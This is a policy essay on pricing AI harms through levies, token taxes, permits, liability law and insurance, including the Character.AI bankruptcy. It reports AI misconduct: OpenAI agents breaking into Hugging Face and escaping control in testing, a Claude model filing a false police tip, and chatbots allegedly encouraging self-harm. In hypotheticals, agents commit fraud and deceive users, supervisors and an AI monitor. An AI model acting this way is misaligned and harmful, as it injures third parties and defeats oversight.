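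The staff complain of higher power prices, strained water supplies and possible job losses, but they don't base the tax rate on any of these. They want steady revenue from the companies that are causing the boom and are most able to pay, and Wyden would give priority to helping people hurt by AI's effects on the economy. Two data centres with the same receipts would owe the same tax even if one ran on coal and the other on wind. Using less electricity would lower the tax only for a company paying the minimum, which is based on costs that include power.

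Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the plan could push tax rates on data centres above 100% (Michel, *Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, 2026). For example, an operator that takes in $100 and keeps $2 of profit would owe $3 under a 3% tax, which is 150% of its profit. A corrective tax can justifiably exceed profit, because an activity that makes $2 for its owner and does $3 of damage to other people ought to stop. But Wyden's tax would fall just as heavily on a low-margin operator that did very little damage.

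Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to go further than Wyden and have proposed a nationwide moratorium on new data centres (Becker, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, 2026). In Australia, Senator David Pocock also proposed a percentage levy, set at 5%, in October 2026. A levy set as a percentage of a price rises with that price, whether or not harm increases.

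### Token taxes

The most developed proposal for a token tax comes from Irwin and colleagues. The company selling a model's output would pay a percentage of its token bill once its revenue passed a threshold. The money would go to the user's country, so countries without AI companies would still collect it, and moving servers abroad wouldn't change the tax owed. Irwin and colleagues concede that the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to against European taxes on digital services.

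Tax offices don't know how many tokens AI companies produce, so Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud provider running a model check the company's reports against the provider's own logs. If that didn't work, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, based on average use. As a last resort, the company would have to open its system to auditors. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to check reports against logs or set standard amounts reliably, so auditors would need full access for now. A company charged a standard amount would also have no tax savings from making its answers shorter.

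The 10% rate in their example is only an illustration. A tax like this is meant to bring the tax on work done by machines close to the tax on work done by people, so the benchmark is the tax rate on wages, and harm to third parties doesn't come into it. The reason is a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

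Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable labour shrinks when the tax rises. With ε at 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of national income when α is 40% to 18% when α is 80%. If AI raised α that much, governments would need another source of money.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations, partly because token counts are steadier. If a developer finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations falls by half, although the text displaces as much human work as before. They say a token tax would stay the same, which is true of a fixed charge per token. Their own tax is a percentage of the bill, however, so it would also fall if competition forced the developer to pass its savings on to customers. A tax meant to price pollution should fall in this case, because half the operations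 should use roughly half the electricity.

Taxing only what consumers buy, as they recommend, also has a practical problem. Many consumers pay a flat monthly subscription for AI, or nothing at all. A percentage tax on subscriptions would be easy to collect, but someone who asks one question a month would pay as much as someone who asks a thousand.

### Tradable permits

A government could also limit the total amount of computing and let companies trade permits for it, as the United States did with sulphur dioxide from power plants. *AI Cap-and-Trade* favours this approach. The government would set the quantity and let the market set the price, whereas with a tax it sets the price and companies decide how much computing to do. Officials would not have to put a dollar value on harm, but they would still need some idea of how much computing is too much.

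The right number of permits for computing operations is hard to judge when the technology changes quickly. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold in a year. At that rate, the same number of permits would allow models that would have needed six times as much computing a year earlier. New chips also do more operations per kilowatt-hour, so the same number of permits would come with less and less pollution. A fixed limit on operations would thus limit pollution more tightly over time while limiting the harms from capable models less.

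There is less need for a separate permit for carbon. Data centres in the European Union already pay for some of their emissions through their electricity prices, because power plants are covered by an emissions trading system. Faivre and Cen warn against charging again for environmental harm that another tax already covers. An extra carbon levy on data centres in Europe would do this, but a levy for the cost of new power lines would not.

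### The objection that compute is an intermediate good

Many economists would reject most of these levies whatever the rate. Computing is an intermediate good, something businesses buy to make something else. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government able to tax final products as it likes should, under certain conditions, leave the goods that businesses buy from one another untaxed. A tax on final products changes what people buy, but a tax on inputs also changes how companies make things, which wastes resources without raising more money than a tax on final products could.

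Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $80 of computing or with $85 of older software and staff time, and chooses computing. A 10% tax on computing raises its cost to $88, so the insurer goes back to the old method. Society now spends $85 on a job that could have cost $80, and the tax raises no money. A tax on insurance policies would have raised money without affecting the choice of method.

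Taxes on inputs also compound. If a company buys $100 of tokens with a 10% tax, adds $100 of its own work and sells the result as tokens for $210, the next tax is $21, for a total of $31 on $200 of value. A single company doing both steps would pay $20, so the tax gives companies a reason to merge. Because so many industries use computing, a tax on it would raise costs across much of the economy, including for products whose buyers may not think of themselves as AI users.

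Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between taxing the stock of AI capital, such as chips and data centres, and taxing the flow of services it produces over several years. Taxing the stock discourages investment, which leaves less computing to use later. Taxing the services that consumers buy has little effect on investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax final sales of AI services and not the equipment. They see this as the right policy while people remain the main consumers. If AI systems ever came to use most of the economy's resources as well as produce most of its output, taxing human consumption would no longer raise enough revenue, and governments would have to decide what share of the AI capital itself to take.

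The usual reply is that Diamond and Mirrlees's result assumes no external costs are left uncorrected. In the insurer's case, suppose the computing also does $8 of pollution damage. Its full cost is then $88, and the tax saves $3 by moving the insurer back to the $85 method. If the damage is only $3, the full cost is $83 and the same tax wastes $2. So the objection doesn't rule out all input levies, but it does mean the rate has to be based on the harm. This reply doesn't justify a levy set to fill a budget gap or to match the taxes on wages, and Virginia's tax and Wyden's plan both appear to be levies of that kind. Virginia's may still do some good, because its rate is well below most estimates of the damage.

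Opponents can answer that computing has external benefits too. A company that uses it to discover a new material or a better algorithm rarely captures all the value, because others copy the idea. The correct charge is the external cost minus the external benefit. If a kilowatt-hour does 10 cents of damage and brings other people 4 cents of benefit, the tax should be 6 cents. If the benefit is 15 cents, the government should pay a 5-cent subsidy.

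Irwin and colleagues discuss the worry that a tax would stop AI from becoming cheap and spreading widely. It's hard to know how much weight to give this worry. Much of what people call the benefits of AI goes to paying customers and is already reflected in what they are willing to pay. A lower price mostly helps these buyers and isn't by itself an external benefit. The spillovers come from particular uses, above all research, while the pollution depends on which power plant is running. A research subsidy would reward the spillovers directly. Leaving all electricity untaxed would reward a coal-powered data centre that recommends videos as much as a wind-powered laboratory.

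### Tax breaks as negative levies

Governments also subsidise data centres, mostly through tax breaks. Ramzanali counts $75 billion of federal tax breaks in 2025 for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia combined, including breaks unrelated to AI. One that does matter for AI is 100% bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole price of a server from its taxable profit in the first year instead of spreading it over several. Compared with five equal yearly deductions, and assuming a 5% interest rate, this would be worth about $1.90 on a $100 server at the 21% corporate tax rate, equivalent to a subsidy of about 2% of the server's price.

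Wyden's plan would end this for new data centres, along with two other breaks, one for investment in poor areas and one for property trusts. The staff think no estimate of public benefit supports keeping them, because companies are already spending heavily without needing encouragement. But an economist who opposes taxing business inputs would let every company deduct its equipment at once and exempt that equipment from sales tax. A break tilts investment towards data centres only if other industries don't get it. This kind of neutrality is the common theme among the experts Leddy surveys in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

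Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law, more than three times what the electricity tax should raise in a year. Staff of the state's audit commission estimate that the state gets back 22 cents in revenue for each dollar it gives up (Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). The exemption comes to more than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a tax of 1.1 cents, when spread over the 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours that the tax would need to reach its target. If other businesses pay sales tax on their own equipment, Virginia still subsidises data centres on balance.

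## Which AI harms can be charged through the courts?

Most of these levies and tax breaks take no account of whether a company's AI has hurt anybody. Liability makes companies pay for harm, but only when the harm leads to a successful claim. How often that happens depends partly on what a claimant must prove.

### Three rules of liability

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent, a model that can act by itself over the internet, to start a profitable online business. The agent sends out fraudulent emails, steals strangers' identities and hides this from the user. Under any liability rule, the victims would have to prove that they suffered a loss and that the agent caused it. What else they would have to prove depends on the rule.

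Under negligence, the victims must also show that a company failed to take a precaution a reasonable company would have taken, and that the precaution would have prevented the theft. For example, the developer might have skipped a standard test for deceptive behaviour, or the deployer, which sells the agent as a service, might have let the agent send unlimited emails unchecked. If both followed standard practice, the victims get no compensation.

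Under product liability, the victims must show that the agent was defective. In Europe, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts in many American states ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the victims need only prove their loss and its cause. American courts apply this rule to blasting with explosives, but they haven't settled whether it covers building or running an advanced AI model.

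| Rule | What a victim must prove about the developer | What a victim must prove about the deployer | Reason to go beyond standard practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It left out a reasonable precaution when building the model | It left out a reasonable precaution when using the model | Little |
| Product liability | The model was defective | The product it sold was defective, even if the fault lay in the model | Some |
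| Strict liability | Its model caused the harm | Its use of the model caused the harm | Strong, if enough harms lead to a claim |

Suppose a developer already uses every standard safeguard, and its model still does $10 million of harm a year. A new safeguard would cost $2 million a year and halve the harm. Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm would spend $2 million to avoid $5 million in liability. Under negligence, the developer expects to owe nothing either way, so the safeguard would only add to its costs. In principle, a court could find the developer careless for leaving out a precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. But the victim would have to identify the precaution and prove that it works, which is hard if no company has tried it.

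Even strict liability doesn't guarantee that the developer adopts the safeguard. If only a quarter of the harm leads to successful claims, the safeguard saves the developer $1.25 million in damages but costs $2 million. In this example, the safeguard pays for itself only if at least 40% of the harm leads to successful claims.

### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive treats software as a product, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) confirms that this includes AI systems and software that customers use online. A company is liable for a defect even if it was careful.

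The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the text published by the Council of the EU makes this easier. Once a victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If a case is too technical to prove in the usual way, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage, and doesn't have to explain how an AI model works inside. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

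If a deployer builds a developer's defective model into its own product, the victim can claim the full loss from either company. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model counts as the manufacturer of the new version. Companies can't use contracts to avoid liability to victims.

The directive gives companies some reason to go beyond standard practice, because courts consider what the public may expect, not what competitors do. But a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This weakens the incentive to look for unknown dangers, which is much of what AI safety research does. EU countries may remove this defence for particular product types if they can justify doing so.

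Under the directive, only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an agent under its own brand isn't liable under the directive for money the agent loses. If a criminal locked a dental practice's patient records, the practice couldn't claim either, because the directive excludes data used for work. A patient could claim only after suffering one of the listed kinds of damage, such as a medically recognised psychological injury.

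A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap by making negligence claims over AI easier to prove, for businesses as well as individuals. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that a centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

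The new product rules may also take effect at different times in different countries. EU directives generally bind companies only once a country has written them into its own law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

### American law and proposals

In the United States, most claims of this kind fall under state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle that question for AI systems by treating them as products under federal law. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly when they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

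Weil helped to design a narrower bill in Rhode Island, Senate Bill 358, for cases like the agent that steals identities. In such a case the user is innocent, and under the state's current law nobody pays if the victims can't name a precaution that the developer missed. The bill would make the developer liable if victims proved that the agent's conduct would be unlawful for a human, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. For wrongs such as fraud, which depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, the court could assume that an AI system had the same state of mind as a person who acted that way, unless the developer showed otherwise.

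The Rhode Island bill would not help the dental practice, because the user in that case meant to do harm. The practice would have a strong claim against the criminal, who probably can't be found or has no money, and a weak negligence claim against the developer.

Congress has considered blocking state rules like these. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's liability law by itself, and states have kept suing AI companies.

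### Two incidents from 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than four months after the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community as a whole. OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and has strengthened its safeguards, and that the state is singling it out for something every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

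The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The per-violation penalties wouldn't necessarily match the harm. They would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users instead.

The case also gives a rough idea of how often harm reaches a court. California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). So outsiders could have learned of about a third of the incidents from the company. If half of the victims who knew the cause sued, and half of those won or settled, about one incident in twelve would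 lead to a payment. In Shavell's model, that is close to the threshold when one firm in ten does nearly all the damage, and well below the threshold of 0.45 when half the firms are dangerous.

But this estimate counts incidents, while the comparison with a tax depends on the share of the harm that leads to a claim. Some of the 80 incidents may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. If one break-in did 80% of the total damage, and a claim over it had a 50% chance of success, OpenAI would expect to pay for 40% of the damage even if no other incident reached a court.

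Large harms are probably also easier to notice, though this case may make them look easier to notice than they usually are. California says that OpenAI learned of the break-in days later, from Hugging Face. Hugging Face is an AI company and has the skill to investigate an attack, which a dental practice would lack.

That same July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable. Nobody is likely to sue over a harm as small as the few minutes an officer may have spent on it. The loss could have been serious if the police had acted on the tip and questioned an innocent person, but that person might never have learned that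 an AI model was responsible.

The police tip and the break-in both arose in testing or internal use, so a tax on token sales would not have applied to either. The EU's new directive has a similar gap, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves it never put the product on the market or into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability law that covers the testing and development of AI.

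### What keeps harm out of court

A victim first has to find out which model was involved. California had the power to demand documents from OpenAI, yet it complains that it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Victims usually have to sue before a court will order a company to hand over evidence, and the EU's disclosure rule helps only those who already know which company to sue. A criminal who runs a published model on a private computer leaves no record with the model's developer. The model is easiest to identify when the harm comes from a conversation that the user or the user's family can still read. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over chatbots that allegedly gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged people to hurt themselves or others.

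Even a victim who knows which model was involved has to prove that it made a difference. Suppose a criminal attacks 100 dental practices and breaks into 50 with a model's help, but would have broken into 20 without it. The model caused 30 of the 50 break-ins, or 60%. A court that asks whether the model more likely than not made the difference would charge the developer for all 50. If 30 attacks would have succeeded without the model, it caused 20 of the 50 break-ins, or 40%, and the same court would charge the developer for none. Better evidence about each attack would reduce these errors, but victims rarely have it.

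Several parties could usually be sued for a harm from AI. Suppose a developer could prevent a $10 million loss with a safeguard that costs $6 million, but expects to split any damages equally with the deployer. The safeguard would save the developer only $5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it, though society would be $4 million better off. The two companies could solve this with a contract in which the deployer pays part of the cost. Such a contract is harder to arrange when the other wrongdoer is a criminal. Under the EU directive, a criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes. In the United States, someone else's deliberate crime can end the developer's liability if the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

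Many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. If a claim costs $50,000 to bring and the victim lost $20,000, the victim usually won't sue. A class action can combine small claims when one company has harmed many people in the same way. Januschewsky notes that the new EU rules drop a €500 threshold for property damage, but this matters little if a lawyer costs more than the loss.

Some harms have no identifiable victim with a claim large enough to sue over, so a government may have to act instead. In its complaint against OpenAI, California argues that businesses and the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A single firm that has bought better security software could hardly sue over its share of that cost. A public nuisance claim lets the state act for everyone affected, but its main purpose is to stop the danger, and it wouldn't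 repay each firm for its software.

For other harms the law offers no remedy, however good the evidence. A household that pays $8.91 more a month for electricity has paid a lawful price, and American courts generally won't award damages to customers who claim that a price approved by a regulator was too high. Usually nobody can sue over a political falsehood that isn't about a particular person. Many American courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the dental practice could lose even if it proved everything else.

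| Cost | Main obstacle | Probability of suit |
|---|---|---|
| Power bills and pollution | No legal wrong, or no traceable cause | Close to zero |
| Physical injury linked to a chatbot or agent | Proving the cause | Fairly high when a record survives |
| Break-ins by a company's own agents | Finding out, and small losses | Perhaps half for large ones, close to zero for small ones |
| Crimes that users commit with a model | Tracing, causation and the user's own responsibility | Low |
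| Misinformation and general security costs | No single victim and often no remedy | Close to zero, except when a state sues |
| Catastrophe | Collecting the money | High if the cause is clear and courts still work, but most damages would go unpaid |

These are judgements from a handful of cases, not measurements. They suggest that the second class of costs, traceable harms to identifiable victims, varies in how easily it can be charged through the courts. An injured person with a transcript has a much better chance of recovering damages than a business that a criminal attacked with the help of a model, though both can describe their loss exactly.

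### Weil's case and the reply

Weil argues that liability is a good fit for AI partly because people disagree so much about its dangers. A regulator has to decide how strict to be before anybody knows who is right, while a court can wait and charge for the harm that occurs. Liability also covers harm to people who aren't the developer's customers. Someone whose identity an agent stole can't put pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor, as an unhappy customer can.

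Dean Ball, a technology policy researcher, replies that liability is a poor way to govern the development of advanced AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he objects that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards for AI, in whatever order cases reached them. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Lawyers prefer to sue defendants with money, so a developer might face a suit over a product that another company built carelessly on its model. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

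The objection about expertise is strongest against negligence, where a court has to decide what a careful AI developer would have done. Weil points out that strict liability removes that question, but the court would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which can be just as technical, as the dental practices example shows. Ball also notes that nearly all claims end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce rulings that guide later courts. A settlement still makes the company pay, so it counts towards the probability of suit.

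Courts are slow as well. California filed its case quickly, but a judgment could take years, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved. Weil accepts that judges may develop the law too slowly and wants legislatures to set the rules in advance. He argues that companies change their behaviour when they expect to have to pay, so the rules can work before anybody wins a case. This only works if companies believe that victims will trace harm to them, and a strict liability statute doesn't make tracing easier.

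Ball's deeper objection is to holding developers liable for misuse. Nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster used a telephone, and Ball thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy. In his view, a developer that had to pay for everything people did with its model would be paying for the harms of civilisation itself. The comparison is weaker where developers can do more than a phone company to prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or watching for suspicious users. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries protected from such suits are among the most heavily regulated in America.

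Ball would let AI developers opt into yearly safety checks by private bodies licensed by the government. Certified developers would be immune from claims over users' misuse unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. In cases like the attack on the dental practice, a suit against the developer already has a low chance of success, and the immunity would usually reduce it to zero. The developer would then take precautions to keep its certificate rather than to avoid being sued. The immunity wouldn't cover what a developer's systems do on their own. More than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, Ball wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from testing and began defrauding people, the company should probably be liable.

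## What if the harm exceeds what the company can pay?

A company is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than its assets and insurance can cover, so the people it harmed can't collect all they are owed. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm. On average, that risk costs other people $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million.

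If q is the chance of the harm, H its size and A the most the company can pay, the company expects to pay

q × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. Even if every victim sued and won, this developer would pay for only 1% of the harm, as if 99 victims in 100 had never gone to court.

The developer therefore has little reason to take precautions. A safeguard that halves the chance of disaster prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the developer only $5 million, so the developer won't spend more than that on it. A faster way to shut the model down might instead halve the damage, from $100 billion to $50 billion. That also prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the developer nothing, because a disaster of either size would bankrupt it.

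A company worth $1 trillion might be unable to pay $100 billion in damages, because much of its market value is the profit that investors expect in future, and that would shrink quickly if its model had just caused a disaster. Courts could make each company involved liable for the full amount. Weil thinks this would raise the largest harm that companies could pay for by less than a factor of ten, as he wrote in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal. There might also be no court to sue in after the worst catastrophes.

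### Charging before the harm happens

A charge on expected harm avoids this problem because the company owes it while it still has money. For the developer in the example, the charge would be $1 billion, or 1% of the possible $100 billion in damages. That is everything the developer owns, so it would have to raise the money from investors, who would provide it only if they expected the model to earn more than that. If they refused, the developer wouldn't release the model and nobody would bear the risk. If victims can also sue, the charge could fall to $990 million under Shavell's rule for combining a tax with liability, because it would cover only 1% of the $99 billion the developer could never pay.

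To set the charge, the state would have to know the chance of the harm and its size. If officials put the chance at 0.1% when it is really 1%, they would charge $100 million and leave nine tenths of the risk unpriced. If they put it at 10%, they would charge $10 billion and block a model that would bring society $5 billion in benefits against $1 billion in expected harm. They would have no past AI catastrophes to check either figure against.

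To reward precautions, officials would also need to know how much each safeguard lowers the risk. If the charge stays at $1 billion with or without the safeguard that halves the chance of disaster, it gives the developer no more reason to install it than before. A levy on compute has the same problem.

### Character.AI

A company can become judgment-proof without causing a catastrophe. Character.AI, founded in 2021, lets people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, and by 2023 it was valued at $1 billion. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families accused it of showing their children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence, and the company later filed for bankruptcy, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties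 to teen suicides* (2026).

The families also sued Google. Their lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working there (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). In August 2024, Google had rehired both founders and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Nolan reports that the companies admitted no liability in the court filings and did not disclose the terms, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the families would get or which defendant would pay. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that the settlements with children in Colorado still needed a judge's approval at the end of July.

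Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had left it short of cash. The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), whose figures include the chief executive's statement to the court as reported by 404 Media. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It had $50 million to $100 million in assets and, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, more than $50 million in debts.

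In early December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...* (2026) in The News International. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The two bids total a little over $52 million, about 5% of what the company was worth on paper in 2023. The court has set a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

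American bankruptcy law lets a company sell its assets "free and clear" of claims if it meets certain conditions, as Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains. After such a sale, victims generally have to claim against the proceeds alongside the other creditors, while the new owner runs the business without the old debts. Character.AI asked for a sale on those terms in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Smirks and Pangs' contract of 16 November, when its offer was still $10 million, required a court order that the buyer had no liability for users' past interactions with the bots. If the judge approves such an order, a family whose child came to harm in 2025 but who hasn't sued yet will probably have no claim against the platform's new owner.

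Making the buyer responsible for old claims might not leave victims much better off, because bidders would offer less for a business that came with lawsuits. The shortage of money also began before the auction. Two years earlier, Google had paid $2.7 billion for a deal that included the founders and a licence to the technology, but a family that sues today can't collect from what Google acquired unless it can show that Google itself is responsible. The families who settled had Google as a co-defendant, while later claimants may be able to collect only from what is left of Character.AI.

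A levy would at least have collected some money in time. A 10% levy on the company's computing bill would have raised about $16.6 million in 2024 and $12 million in 2025, if its spending had stayed the same. That is more than the cash in the winning bid for the platform. But the money would have gone to the treasury unless the government had put it into a compensation fund. The levy would also have added to the company's losses.

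The lawsuits did seem to change the product. After they began, the company added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources, and it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its bots. Regulators and senators were also pressing it, so we can't credit the lawsuits alone, but the company had money to lose when it made these changes.

### Weil's punitive damages

Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, so Weil would charge for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that its owner can pay for. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants badly ill, and they sue.

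Each participant has suffered $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The jury also decides that releasing a system like this carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, too large for any company or insurer to cover. The expected cost of that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would divide the $2 billion among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The company would pay $2.01 billion in all. The catastrophe never happened, but the system is now known to deceive people, and its owners probably couldn't have known beforehand that the deception would be small.

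In this example the company bears the full cost of the risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If there was a one-in-ten chance of an accident like the drug trial, the company would expect to pay a tenth of $2 billion when it decided to release the system. To make up for this, the award would have to be

q × H / w

where w is the chance that a smaller accident leads to a successful claim. With w at 10%, the award comes to $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant. The $1 billion developer couldn't pay even the original $2.01 billion. So the remedy is strongest against rich companies, and where smaller accidents are likely.

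Weil concedes that the scheme works poorly where companies expect smaller accidents to be rare. In the comments on his summary, he adds that he isn't sure any politically feasible policy would do much about catastrophes that come without warning. He also accepts that companies might prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer could train its model never to mislead patients, which would prevent another drug trial scandal but might leave the model just as likely to deceive people when more is at stake. Weil's answer is to base the award partly on how far the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk, but a jury would find that very hard to judge.

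American law also stands in the way:

- Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and victims of an AI accident could seldom prove either. Weil wants courts or legislatures to drop this requirement.
- Courts dislike awards that are many times larger than the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution. Weil's award is 200 times the participants' loss. At nine times, they would get $90 million between them, less than 5% of the $2 billion.
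- Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on a disaster that didn't happen. The closest may be a 1993 case, *TXO v. Alliance*, in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more. But the potential victim there was the plaintiff, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the lawsuit.

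Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. A statute could remove the malice requirement, but it couldn't override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face may be the closest example so far of the kind of warning he has in mind. California has asked for the profits from the alleged violations and a fixed penalty for each one, but neither is based on how much worse the break-in could have been. Private settlements cause a similar problem, because a jury can't award damages for the wider risk if the parties settle first, as Character.AI and the families did.

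### The objection that the harms are too large for courts

Weil was replying to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung in Lawfare, a website about law and national security. By his account, they think lawsuits can't deal adequately with very large harms and should mostly fill gaps until regulators write rules. They worry that courts will adapt too slowly, that the threat of lawsuits won't deter reckless developers, and that strict liability could hold back innovation.

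The dispute over large harms is partly about who can estimate the risk. If the jury in the drug trial case put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, each participant would get $2 million; at 2%, each would get $200 million. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when deciding how strict to be. The jury also makes its estimate later, after the system's failure has revealed something about how dangerous it is, and with advice from experts on both sides.

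That is a good reply about the quality of the evidence, but it doesn't cover developers who haven't had an accident. A regulator's charge or safety rule applies to all of them. Under Weil's scheme they pay nothing until something goes wrong, and the developer of an equally dangerous system whose first failure is the catastrophe never pays. A regulator can also revise a bad estimate the next year, while a mistaken $2 billion award may bankrupt a company before anyone can correct it.

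Weil argues that strict liability stops only projects whose risks outweigh their benefits. He also thinks safety rules would hold back innovation at least as much for the same reduction in risk, because officials know less than developers about which precautions work. His argument assumes awards are about right on average. If juries tend to overestimate the chance of catastrophe after seeing an AI system deceive sick people, punitive damages would also stop some worthwhile projects.

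### Insurance as a price paid in advance

Weil's compulsory insurance scheme would require a company to have cover before training a powerful model, based on the dangerous capabilities the model was likely to have, and again before releasing it, based on the capabilities that tests had found. A company that couldn't find an affordable policy could go ahead only if it had enough capital from its investors to cover the risk itself. Weil admits that this is a hybrid of liability and regulation.

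The premium works like a charge collected in advance, but it can reflect precautions. An insurer that estimates a 1% chance each year of a $500 million claim would charge at least $5 million a year. If the developer shows that a new safeguard halves the chance, the premium can fall by $2.5 million a year, which more than covers a safeguard that costs $1 million a year. The insurer has a reason to check that the safeguard works because it will pay the claim, whereas an official who sets a levy too low loses nothing personally.

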